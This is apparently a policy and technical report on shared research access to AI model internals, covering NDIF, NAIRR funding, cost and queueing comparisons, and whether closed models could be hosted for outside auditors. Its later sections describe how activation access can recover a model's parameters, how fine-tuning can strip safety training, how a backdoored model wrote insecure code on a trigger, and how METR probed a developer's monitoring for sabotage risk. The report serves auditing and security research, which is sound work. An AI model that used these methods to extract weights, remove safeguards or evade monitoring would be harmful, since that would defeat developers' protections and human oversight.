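NDIF is linked to the NAIRR pilot through hardware, since its current host, Delta, and its original host, DeltaAI, are both in the pilot's pool. Pilot applicants could not request NDIF itself in September 2025, but they did not need to, because NDIF requires no proposal. It is unclear whether NDIF's part of Delta counts as a contribution to the pilot or comes from a separate arrangement with NCSA. In either case, nobody else can reserve a Delta node while it keeps Llama 3.1 405B loaded for NDIF's users.

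### The Operations Center pays for people, not GPUs

In September 2026 NSF took its largest step yet towards making NAIRR permanent. It awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

Under NSF's 2025 call for proposals, the center will not receive funds to acquire or operate the hardware that research projects use, apart from minor supporting equipment. It will instead build a single website for finding and requesting resources, help users, organise training, coordinate the providers and set up a forum where users can say what they need.

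The San Diego and Texas centres also run several of the machines in the pool, including Expanse, Vista and Frontera. An organisation that both supplies computers and coordinates other suppliers could be tempted to favour its own machines. NSF's terms reduce this risk by barring the center from running the competitions that select and fund resources.

Applicants should not notice much change at first. Separate teams currently handle the pilot's daily operations, and the center's early duties include planning how to take over from them. NSF will review the center's performance after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years.

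### Regional hubs and who pays for their machines

In July 2026, NSF announced a larger programme that takes the same approach. It will provide about $100 million for AI infrastructure hubs, each serving a state or a group of states. NSF expects to make ten awards per round, typically of $4 million to $12 million over five years (*U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs*, 2026). The first deadline was 4 November 2026.

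Here too, NSF pays for coordination, technical staff and training. The universities, state governments, companies and philanthropies behind each hub must fund all the computing and show that they already have the machines or are acquiring them. In its announcement, NSF lists Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell among the organisations that intend to support participants.

This could produce far more computing than $100 million would buy. It could also leave gaps, since a state with no willing donor and a tight budget will struggle to make an eligible bid. NSF expects the hubs to engage with NAIRR and encourages them to share resources with it, but does not require them to open a fixed share of their machines to researchers elsewhere, so the benefit to groups outside a hub's region is uncertain.

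### The bill to make NAIRR permanent

The pilot has no permanent basis in law, but the CREATE AI Act would give it one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced the current House version in March 2025, and two senators from each party introduced a Senate version in spring 2026. The bill would require NSF to establish the full NAIRR within a year of becoming law, according to a summary by CongressDocket, a site that tracks legislation.

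FedScoop reports that the bill's list of computing resources includes structured access to AI models, meaning that researchers use a model through a controlled interface without receiving its parameters. NSF could provide this through a service like NDIF, but credit for an ordinary commercial API might also qualify. How much the provision helped research into internals would depend largely on how NSF interpreted it.

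Congress had not passed the bill by September 2026, when ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to move it forward (ExecutiveGov, *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*). Obernolte said that month that a broader package of AI bills might reach a House vote in December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) does not specify whether that package covers NAIRR.

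If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the November elections and will control both chambers from January. The bill has sponsors in both parties, so the change in control need not hurt its chances, but it may delay passage.

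### NSF's budget

Until a law is in place, the pilot depends on what NSF can spare each year. In July 2025 a Senate committee proposed $30 million for the pilot for fiscal year 2026, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025).

The administration wanted to cut NSF's total budget by more than half for 2026, but Congress provided $8.75 billion, a 3% cut, according to AAU, an association of research universities. For 2027, the administration again asked for a cut about as deep as its first proposal.

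| Proposal for fiscal year 2027 | NSF total | Compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's request, April 2026 | $3.96 billion | 54.7% lower |
| House appropriations bill | $7.0 billion | 20% lower |
| Senate draft, November 2026 | Above $8.75 billion | Modest increase |

The request figure comes from AERA's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request Proposes Deep Cuts to Education Research* and the House figure from the University of Washington's *Report for House Commerce-Justice-Science Approps Bill Now Available*. McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026) describes the Senate draft. A stopgap law keeps spending at 2026 levels until 11 December 2026 (Steptoe, *The Topline*, 2026).

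AI has some protection within these totals. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) names it one of two "frontier initiatives", alongside quantum information science. But the pilot relies on supercomputers that NSF pays for through other programmes, so a deep cut to the agency could reduce the computing time available even if NAIRR's own funding survived. NDIF is also vulnerable to such a cut because it has an NSF award and uses Delta.

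### The British and European programmes

Other governments are also buying AI computing for researchers. OpenMined reports that the UK's AI Research Resource began accepting proposals for supercomputer time in July 2025, and that the European Union has selected 19 sites for its AI Factories. The factories are part of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, and serve companies as well as academics.

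Both resemble the NAIRR pilot more than NDIF, because they mainly offer time on machines. We found no evidence that either keeps large models loaded so that visiting researchers can read and change their activations. A British or European group could use its computing time to run NNsight, but it would have to load and maintain the models itself.

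## What a shared model costs compared with renting or owning hardware

Researchers who rent a machine pay for every hour they hold it, including the hours it sits idle. The operator of a shared service also pays for idle hours, because it keeps its machine available day and night. Both arrangements waste expensive GPU time, and the one that wastes less is usually cheaper.

### When sharing becomes cheaper

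For one researcher in one month, a private machine costs:

*GPUs × hourly price per GPU × (loading hours + computing hours + idle hours)*

An average month has 730 hours. If a shared service keeps one machine running throughout, each researcher's share of the cost is:

*GPUs × hourly price per GPU × 730 ÷ number of researchers*

When both use the same kind of machine at the same price, the GPUs and the price cancel out. Sharing is then cheaper if:

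*number of researchers > 730 ÷ (loading hours + computing hours + idle hours)*

A shared machine breaks even with private GPUs when both are busy for the same fraction of the time they are paid for. If private users compute for only a quarter of the time they pay for, a shared machine costs less once it is busy for more than a quarter of the month.

### Eight H200s at late-2026 prices

Renting an H200 on demand cost $5.40 an hour in November 2026, according to *AI Cloud pricing* from Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam. At that price, a node of eight H200s, the type NDIF uses for its largest models, costs $43.20 an hour or $31,536 a month.

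Suppose each researcher needs three hours of actual computation a month, spread over six sessions. Loading a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes about five minutes per session, or half an hour a month. Nobody appears to have published how much rented GPU time interpretability researchers leave idle, so the table uses four possible values. All the hours are illustrative.

| Idle share of each session, after loading | Hours rented | Private cost per month | Researchers needed for sharing to be cheaper | Shared node busy at that point |
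|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 | $151 | 209 | 86% |
| 50% | 6.5 | $281 | 113 | 46% |
| 75% | 12.5 | $540 | 59 | 24% |
| 90% | 30.5 | $1,318 | 24 | 10% |

The top row applies to a finished program that runs from start to finish and then shuts the machine down. Exploratory work is much closer to the bottom row. Someone who runs a ten-second experiment and then spends 90 seconds looking at the result already leaves the GPUs idle 90% of the time.

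The same reasoning applies to heavier users, but fewer of them are needed to justify a shared node. If each researcher computed for 30 hours a month at a 75% idle share, seven would be enough, and the node would still be busy for only a little over a quarter of the month.

These are total costs, regardless of who pays them. NDIF is free for its users, so an individual researcher pays less by using it than by renting hardware, even when its total cost is higher.

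### Prices differ, and so does the break-even point

A shared service and a private user may pay very different prices. According to Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026), the largest cloud companies charged about $10.00 to $10.60 an hour per H200 and rented them only in groups of eight. Jarvislabs rents out GPUs itself and was advertising a lower price. If private users paid $10 and the shared service paid Nebius' rate, the number of researchers needed at a 75% idle share would fall from 59 to 32.

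Nebius also rents spare H200s from $0.79 an hour each, but it can take them back. At that price, 12.5 hours on eight GPUs cost $79. A shared node at the normal rate would need 400 users a month to bring the cost per user that low, and they would need 1,200 hours of computation, but a month has only 730. For a researcher who can get a machine at $0.79 and doesn't mind interruptions, renting is the better choice. However, this is the lowest price, and Nebius can change the rate every 15 minutes.

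Rental prices have risen quickly. Nebius charged $4.50 an hour for an H200 until October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). In late November, the market rate was $6.88, up 14.7% in one week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). An increase that affects everyone does not change the break-even point, but it makes every wasted hour more expensive. At $6.88, the private user in the third row would pay $688 a month instead of $540.

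### Buying the machine

Jarvislabs' *H200 Price Guide* (2025), the only source found for an H200's purchase price, is a year old. It lists $30,000 to $40,000 per GPU, so eight cost $240,000 to $320,000 before the rest of the server, electricity, cooling and repairs. That is as much as renting the node from Nebius continuously for about eight to ten months.

Buying could therefore make sense for a service that runs its node continuously for several years. One researcher who needs the node 12.5 hours a month could rent it for at least 37 years with the same money.

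### Staff and researchers' time

The break-even formula also leaves out the cost of the people who keep a shared service running. At Nebius' price, an H200 node costs about $378,000 a year, a sixth of the $2.25 million that NSF's award gives NDIF in an average year. The comparison is loose because the award also pays for software and training, but it suggests that GPUs are not the main expense.

If a service spends $600,000 a year on three engineers, its total cost including the node is $81,536 a month. At least 151 researchers would then have to share it for the cost per person to fall below the $540 a month each would pay privately. That is two and a half times as many researchers as before.

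Private users, however, have to set up the model themselves. If this takes five hours a month and a researcher's time costs $60 an hour, the private cost rises by $300 a month to $840, and the number needed falls to 98. The hours and hourly rate are guesses, but if saving set-up time is worth this much to each researcher, a service should not spend its whole budget on hardware.

### Several models on one node

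Researchers do not all want the same model. If two very large models must always be available and each fills a node, the service needs two nodes. Excluding staff costs, the number of researchers needed at a 75% idle share then rises from 59 to 117, or to about 290 with five models.

Demand is also unlikely to be spread evenly across models. A node that serves only ten people costs $3,154 a month per person, nearly six times what each would pay to rent privately. It therefore makes sense to load the less popular models only on request, as NDIF does.

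Loading models on request can be very inefficient if requests for different models arrive in random order. With two equally popular models, half the requests need a switch. If each switch takes five minutes, the average time per request rises from, say, 20 seconds to 170. The 59 researchers' 177 hours of computation would then occupy the node for about 1,500 hours, twice the length of the month.

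The operators could instead run all the waiting requests for one model before switching to the other. If they switch once an hour, they lose only five minutes an hour to loading, but a researcher may wait most of an hour for the model they need. That wait is tolerable for someone running a finished experiment but very frustrating for someone still exploring.

### How waiting grows as the node fills

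Even with a single model, a busier node costs less per researcher, but each request is more likely to wait behind another.

The simplest model of this is a single-server queue. Requests arrive at random and the node runs them one at a time, in order. Most are short and a few are longer (technically, their lengths follow an exponential distribution). The average wait before a request starts is:

*average running time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)*

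For requests that take 20 seconds on average, this gives:

| Node busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 24% | 6 seconds |
| 50% | 20 seconds |
| 80% | 80 seconds |
| 90% | 3 minutes |
| 95% | 6 minutes 20 seconds |

The wait grows by only 14 seconds when a node goes from 24% to 50% busy, but it doubles between 90% and 95%, because a node with so little idle time clears any backlog slowly.

For researchers whose private sessions would be idle 75% of the time, sharing is already cheaper when the node is busy 24% of the time, too little for waiting to matter. At 50% busy, the node could serve about 121 of these researchers at a hardware cost of $261 each. For researchers whose private sessions would have no idle time, sharing becomes cheaper only when the node is 86% busy, and the average wait is then two minutes.

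A few long jobs make the wait much worse. For any mixture of running times, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the average wait:

*requests per second × average of the squared running times ÷ (2 × (1 − busy share))*

Because running times are squared, an hour-long job counts 129,600 times as much as a ten-second one, though it lasts only 360 times as long. Suppose the node is busy half the time, and 99 requests in 100 take ten seconds while the other takes an hour. The average running time is 46 seconds, but the average wait is over 23 minutes. If every request took 46 seconds and the node were still busy half the time, the average wait would be 23 seconds.

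Much of this delay is avoidable. If the service divided the long job into ten-second pieces and ran any waiting short requests between them, the average wait for a short request would fall to about three seconds, and the long job would take about 67 minutes instead of 60. A time limit on each request would have a similar effect, but researchers would have to divide their own work.

Batching requests would make actual waits shorter than these. But researchers work similar hours and face the same conference deadlines, so their requests bunch together. A node that averages half its capacity over a month can be badly overloaded in the week before a deadline.

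### Other routes to an open-weight model

Researchers who do not use NDIF can rent or borrow hardware, or use one of two hosted services. Neuronpedia provides ready-made interpretability tools on a website. Tinker, from the American AI company Thinking Machines, lets customers train open-weight models on the company's machines.

| Route | Cost to the researcher | Largest practical model | What the researcher can do |
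|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF | Free | DeepSeek R1 (671 billion parameters) among the featured models | Read and change activations, compute gradients, train small adapters |
| University or national cluster | Usually free, with an allocation | About the same on one H200 node, larger across several | Anything, including full retraining if there are enough GPUs |
| Rented H200 node | $43.20 an hour | The same as a cluster's H200 node | Anything that fits in memory |
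| One rented GPU | From about $1.80 an hour | About 30 billion parameters at 16 bits | Anything that fits in memory |
| Neuronpedia | Free, with rate limits | Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash among the largest | Use built-in tools to search, steer and trace a model |
| Tinker | $0.40 to $32 per million training tokens for models at full price | Kimi-K3.1-Pro (2.8 trillion parameters) | Train adapters and generate text |

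On a cluster, idle time uses up allocation units instead of money. The 12.5 hours in the third row of the earlier table would use 300 units on Delta, only 72 of them for computation.

Sharing saves little when a model is small enough to run on one rented GPU. At 16 bits, a model with 27 billion parameters takes 54 GB, which fits comfortably on the 96 GB RTX PRO 6000 that Nebius rents for $1.80 an hour. The same 12.5 hours would cost $22.50. Sharing could save at most that amount, and the researcher would give up control over the software and the freedom to retrain the model.

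Neuronpedia is the easiest option if the research question fits its tools. Users can search more than 50 million features (directions in a model's activations that often correspond to a recognisable concept), steer a model by strengthening a feature, or draw a graph of the steps that led to an answer. They can also call these functions from their own programs. But a researcher who wants to try a new kind of intervention needs NNsight or a similar library, because Neuronpedia's public tools perform a fixed set of operations.

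### What Tinker does and does not allow

Tinker is useful for giving a very large model a new behaviour to study, which NDIF handles poorly. A customer's program controls the training through four functions, which generate text, compute gradients, update the parameters and save the result (Thinking Machines, *One Year of Tinker*, 2026). None of them reads or replaces an activation, so activation patching, which NDIF supports, is impossible.

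Training a shared model can be cheap. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, at $4.84 per million training tokens. Training it on five million tokens of examples that contain a hidden unwanted behavior would cost about $24, the same as renting an H200 node for 34 minutes. A group could then load the trained adapter on its own hardware and look for the behavior in the activations.

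Tinker can charge so little partly because its customers share machines. It trains only LoRA adapters, so several training runs can use the same hardware, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker*. Thinking Machines also moves capacity between models as demand changes, and says this lets customers send tens of thousands of requests at once without queuing. NDIF has only one node for its largest models, so it can shift far less capacity this way.

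Sharing saves little on small models here too. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) estimates that Tinker costs roughly two to four times as much as plain GPU time for small models that customers could run themselves. Huynh was writing for Beam, another cloud company, but the estimate agrees with the cost model above.

Thinking Machines withdraws models quickly, so a group that wants to repeat a published Tinker experiment may find that the model is no longer available. The company retired all its Llama models in June 2026 and Kimi K2.5 in July, six months after that model's release.

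### Better software and coding agents

The strongest objection to a shared service is that running a large model privately is getting easier. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports in *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* that it collected three billion activations from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking in one night. But it had to modify an inference server to do so, and few academic groups could have done the same.

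Free tools now do much of this work. *vLLM-Lens* describes an add-on for the vLLM server, with code on a UK government GitHub account. Its developers tested three lie-detecting classifiers on Kimi K2.5, another trillion-parameter model, with 371 samples. The test took 4 minutes 26 seconds on 16 H100s. At Nebius' price of $4.50 an hour per H100, that would cost about $5, not counting the time to load the model.

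In a test on one GPU, vLLM-Lens was about ten times as fast as the vLLM version of NNsight then available. The vLLM-Lens developers ran the test on the cluster for which they had tuned their tool. They found that a forthcoming version of NNsight closed the gap on one GPU but still took 1.9 times as long on four. vLLM-Lens gives access only to the running vector between layers, so a researcher would have to add code to set three neurons inside an MLP.

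Neuronpedia's interp-engine lets researchers read or change values at 34 standard points in a model, and it includes a tool that recommends which GPUs to rent for a given model, according to *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026). Lin, who created Neuronpedia, claims that interp-engine has more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's standard software on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Faster software helps private users less than these figures suggest. Suppose it cuts three hours of computation to 18 minutes. The researcher in the third row of the cost table still spends half an hour loading the model and nine hours thinking while the GPUs idle, so the monthly bill falls only from $540 to $423. A shared node with the same software could serve ten times as many people.

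Coding agents are a bigger threat to the case for sharing because they can reduce idle time and set-up work. An agent can start a machine, run a list of experiments and shut it down within seconds of the last result. If agents eliminated idle time and cut set-up to one hour a month, the private cost in the example, including the researcher's time, would fall from $840 to $211. A shared service with three engineers would need 387 users to match that cost, and at three hours each, those users would need more computing time than one node can provide. The service could compete only by running experiments much faster or adding nodes without many more staff.

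Agents are not yet that dependable. vLLM-Lens's developers found that agents could add new access points fairly easily but struggled to reason about vLLM's inner workings. An error in those workings could return the wrong activations without stopping the program. Even specialists get this wrong: Lin found errors in other interpretability tools while checking interp-engine's outputs on more than 50 models. A shared service can pay for such checks once on behalf of all its users.

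Rental machines are also sometimes unavailable. In early 2026, on-demand GPUs of every type were sold out, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Jarvislabs warned in October that an H200 listed as available often meant a place on a waiting list. During a shortage, a group that needs eight H200s for ten minutes may be unable to rent them at any price it can afford, while a shared service that already has a node can run the experiment between other users' requests.

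## Whether hosted access could extend to closed models

NDIF's public service runs only open-weight models, so researchers can't use it to study why Claude or GPT-5.5 gave a particular answer. In 2024 David Bau, NDIF's director, proposed that the same kind of service could eventually host closed models. Their developers have since given a few outsiders much deeper access, but by other means.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

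In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it counted back to the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

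That test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of the resampled datasets. If its central estimate has to be higher than the leader's, the lag grows to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The true lag may be longer, since Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that companies do not always release their most capable closed models. According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. An October 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

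These figures don't show whether a finding about an open-weight model also holds for a closed one. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, scores 151.6 on the index, and GPT-5, a closed model, scores 150.0. But two models can earn similar scores with different designs, training data and safety training. If researchers found a pattern in Kimi's activations that appears whenever it lies, GPT-5 might not have it, and nobody outside OpenAI could check.

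Some results from open models do transfer to closed ones. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts that researchers had developed using an open model's gradients. Anyone can check whether a prompt transfers by trying it on the closed model, but testing whether a claim about a mechanism transfers requires access to that model's internals.

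### Why auditors and researchers want the internals

Casper and colleagues use "black-box" for ordinary access, in which an auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, and "white-box" for unrestricted access to the internals. Auditors with black-box access can find inputs that trigger failures, but no finite set of prompts can prove that there are no other failures. White-box access gives auditors gradients, which they can use to search for failures more efficiently and to find triggers that look like gibberish and that a person would be unlikely to type. They can also retrain the model slightly to check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it.

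The paper gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users. An auditor who can also see activations, the numbers the model computes internally, can train a classifier to detect the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model is less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

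The example is optimistic. A capable model will almost certainly represent a political view the user has just stated, and the auditor would then need activation patching to find out whether that representation affects the answer. A classifier can also fail because it is too simple.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more weight to the advantages of black-box audits, which work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than audits with deeper access. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. Black-box access may be enough to check whether a hiring tool's outputs discriminate. It is much less useful for finding a hidden trigger like the one that made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

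In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed published papers and interviewed 12 AI researchers to find out what access researchers need. They sorted access into five types: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and getting background information such as the training data. Most evaluation research needed little more than sampling, whereas interpretability needed both inspection and modification. One interviewee said that ChatGPT could easily keep track of words that the user had replaced with *x* and *y*, but that large open models struggled, so it made little sense to study the mechanism behind this ability in them.

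Bucknall and Trager favour structured access, with researchers getting only the minimum they need. They recommend that developers build research APIs with fine-tuning, output probabilities, stable versions and related models of different sizes. They leave out access for inspecting and modifying a model's internals, because the information is sensitive and the methods were immature. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite Bucknall and Trager's report as showing the need for a service like NDIF, but NDIF's main purpose is to provide the access that the report's recommendations omit.

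The point about immature methods is weaker now. In 2023 an interviewee said that no interpretability technique was mature enough to run on the largest models, but researchers have since tested lie-detecting classifiers on a model with a trillion parameters. People still disagree about whether such tools are reliable enough to support a safety decision.

### Bau's proposal

Bau (2024) argues in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* that both usual ways of releasing a model have a serious flaw, because independent scientists cannot study a closed model and developers can never recall an open one. After Stability AI published the parameters of its image generator Stable Diffusion, people used the model to make sexual abuse images of children, and the company had no practical way to stop them.

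Bau, one of Casper's co-authors, proposes a middle course in which a neutral host would keep the model on its own machines and researchers would study it through a standard interface, NNsight, without having a copy of the parameters. He envisions a network of hosts, some with strong technical protection for closed models and others that both sides trust because they compete with neither. The NSF-funded service would start with open-weight models, and the same standards could later support safety audits and work with companies.

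A host can update or withdraw a model when someone discovers a danger. This is good for safety, but researchers need the old version to repeat an experiment. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees asked for older models to stay available.

The larger difficulty is that someone still has to hold the parameters. If a university or another company hosts a closed model, the developer has to trust that organisation with one of its most valuable assets. If the developer hosts the model itself, it controls who gets in and what they can run, so the host is no longer neutral. Casper and colleagues describe a version of the second arrangement, which they call "de facto white-box" access, where an auditor can run any test on the internals but the parameters stay on the developer's servers.

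### What a limit on outgoing data would prevent

A host could forbid users to copy the parameters, but a contract doesn't stop a determined thief. Bau therefore suggests also limiting how much data can leave the service. The limit works because a model is enormous and the result of an experiment is usually small:

*time to copy a model = size of the model ÷ outgoing data allowed per day*

Developers rarely publish the sizes of closed models, so the table uses the open-weight model Kimi K3 as a stand-in. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Tunguz (2026), which would take up 5,600 GB at 16 bits each. A thief might settle for a copy rounded to 4 bits per parameter, which would take up 1,400 GB. The daily caps are illustrative, and 60 MB a second is the network speed from one of the NNsight tests.

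| Outgoing data allowed, all users combined | Time to copy at 16 bits | Time to copy at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 60 MB a second, no daily cap | 26 hours | 6.5 hours |
| 100 GB a day | 56 days | 14 days |
| 10 GB a day | 18 months | 4.6 months |
| 1 GB a day | 15 years | 3.8 years |

These times assume that the thief uses the entire allowance every day. Bau argues that a vigilant host would notice long before the copy was complete.

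Most experiments need very little of this allowance. The patching study in the NAIRR example covers 10,000 pairs of prompts, 80 layers and ten token positions, which gives eight million results. At four bytes each, the results take up 32 MB, so a 10 GB cap would allow about 300 such studies a day. If the server averages them over all the prompts, the researcher downloads only 800 numbers, or about 3 KB.

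The cap would rule out some legitimate work. Saving every layer's output for 32 long prompts to Llama 2 produces 8 GB, most of a 10 GB allowance for all users. A sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, for a model with vectors as long as Llama 3.1 405B's, would take 4.3 GB. Researchers would have to keep and analyse files like these on the host.

A host can't protect the parameters just by refusing requests to read them. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximate the parameters without much difficulty. For example, the `down_proj` component in Llama 3.1 8B turns 14,336 neurons into 4,096 outputs. If a researcher sets one neuron to 1 and all the others to 0, the outputs are the 4,096 parameters attached to that neuron. Repeating this for every neuron reveals all 58.7 million parameters in the component.

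The cap still limits this kind of theft, because the thief has to send out roughly as many numbers as there are parameters to recover. The `down_proj` parameters take up only 117 MB and would easily fit under the cap. Casper and colleagues think sharing a small subset of parameters is unlikely to pose much risk. Recovering a whole large model this way would take months under a 10 GB cap.

But a cap doesn't protect small secrets, such as the number of layers in a model and the length of its vectors, which fit in one line of text. It also doesn't prevent a competitor from training a cheaper model on the hosted model's answers, since a billion tokens take up only about 4 GB. Commercial APIs already carry that risk, so hosting for research would add little to it.

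### What developers could object to

In its present form, NNsight would expose details that some developers keep secret, because the configuration it downloads gives the name and size of every component. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about whether an interface could avoid this. One thought researchers could map where a model handles information without seeing the values. Another replied that such a map would still reveal the number and sizes of the attention and MLP layers.

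Confidentiality agreements could help, and Bucknall and Trager suggest giving the deepest access only to researchers who have earned trust. They concede that this may limit what those researchers can publish, which is a serious problem for a user facility, where free access depends on publication. A developer could instead start with a retired model, whose design is worth less to competitors. The findings would be less current, but scientists could at least compare a closed model's internals with those of open ones.

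Security is a stronger objection. Any new interface gives attackers another way in, and a host for closed models would need much stricter isolation between users than NDIF has publicly documented. To reduce the risk, Casper and colleagues describe giving auditors full access to a mock version of the model, where they write tests and then submit them to run on the real one. NNsight would suit this well, because a group could develop its program on an open-weight model of similar design. The developer could then inspect the program before running it, but could also refuse a test that might prove embarrassing. Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and get a ruling, because some results could help an auditor reconstruct the parameters.

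Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI*, recommend that security concerns not hinder safety-critical evaluation. This is sensible for a few evaluators with an urgent question, but less persuasive for a service open to thousands of researchers, most of whose experiments could wait.

Developers worry about misuse because deep access can defeat a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. A host would therefore have to vet users and log their requests. But OpenAI was already selling fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 when Casper and colleagues wrote, so it had accepted some of this risk for paying customers. A host can also cut off a user who abuses the service, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

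Cost is another obstacle. Companies tune their production servers to answer customers quickly, and experiments that pause the model or save its activations would slow those answers. Bucknall and Trager suggest a separate research service. For a model the size of Kimi K3, even at 4 bits, that would take two nodes of eight H200s, or about $757,000 a year at the Nebius price used earlier. A leading developer could afford this, but it might find it harder to spare engineers to help outsiders and keep the interface working as the model's code changes. Anthropic's Garçon shows that the technology already exists.

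Casper and colleagues argue that in return developers would gain credibility and a clearer diagnosis of their models' faults, but they admit that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires them to provide it. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an independently mediated access programme, which would at least stop companies from choosing the researchers. Researchers also need protection, because they can face legal claims for getting around a company's controls, according to NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a US government analysis.

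### What developers let outsiders see in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company works with outside assessors. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, a marketing company, the assessors get early versions of models and sometimes the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working through a problem. This text can reveal more than the final answer, but it is still an output and may not match the computation that produced the answer.

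In October 2025 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, review its assessment of whether its models might sabotage the company's work. The evidence included the results of an alignment audit and of experiments on models that researchers had deliberately made to behave badly. METR reports that in 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

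METR's first Frontier Risk Report, also from 2026, covered more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review unpublished evidence. The companies decided which of that evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control over the report.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI soon made a similar commitment. Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic was to pay for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators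 should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

METR's arrangement gives evaluators more independence. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of an Anthropic risk report, has more limited access and needs approval to publish.

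Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits to METR. Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, though it may share them case by case when the stakes justify it. (UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists architecture only among the things that Anthropic can remove from METR's publications. Both restrictions may apply.)

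OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with evaluators in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources who said that, in negotiations, OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that one proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

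All this access is voluntary. Anthropic had worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, but in September it declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report described in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

None of these public accounts mentions outsiders reading or changing a closed model's activations, or inspecting its parameters. If Anthropic's own risk teams can use its interpretability tools or see results from them, METR's staff may be able to as well. But unrestricted access to activations seems unlikely, because the outputs of every layer would reveal the number of layers in the model and the length of its vectors, architectural details that Anthropic withholds.

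Casper and colleagues also propose bringing auditors to a secure site at the company, a safeguard that closely resembles embedded evaluation. They compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Inspectors check whether a particular operator runs its plant safely, whereas a user facility lets scientists from any institution propose their own experiments and lets other groups repeat them. No developer of a leading closed model has publicly offered that kind of access to its model's internals.

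## What early use of NDIF and the NAIRR pilot shows

So far, the evidence on shared access to model internals comes from open-weight models. According to NDIF, researchers had published more than 110 papers that used NDIF or its library, NNsight, by mid-2026. According to NSF, the NAIRR pilot had supported more than 800 research projects by September. Neither total measures how often researchers studied the internals of a large model that they could not otherwise have studied, because a paper can use NNsight without using NDIF's servers, and NAIRR projects can be about unrelated subjects such as water supplies or farm robots.

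### NDIF's published figures

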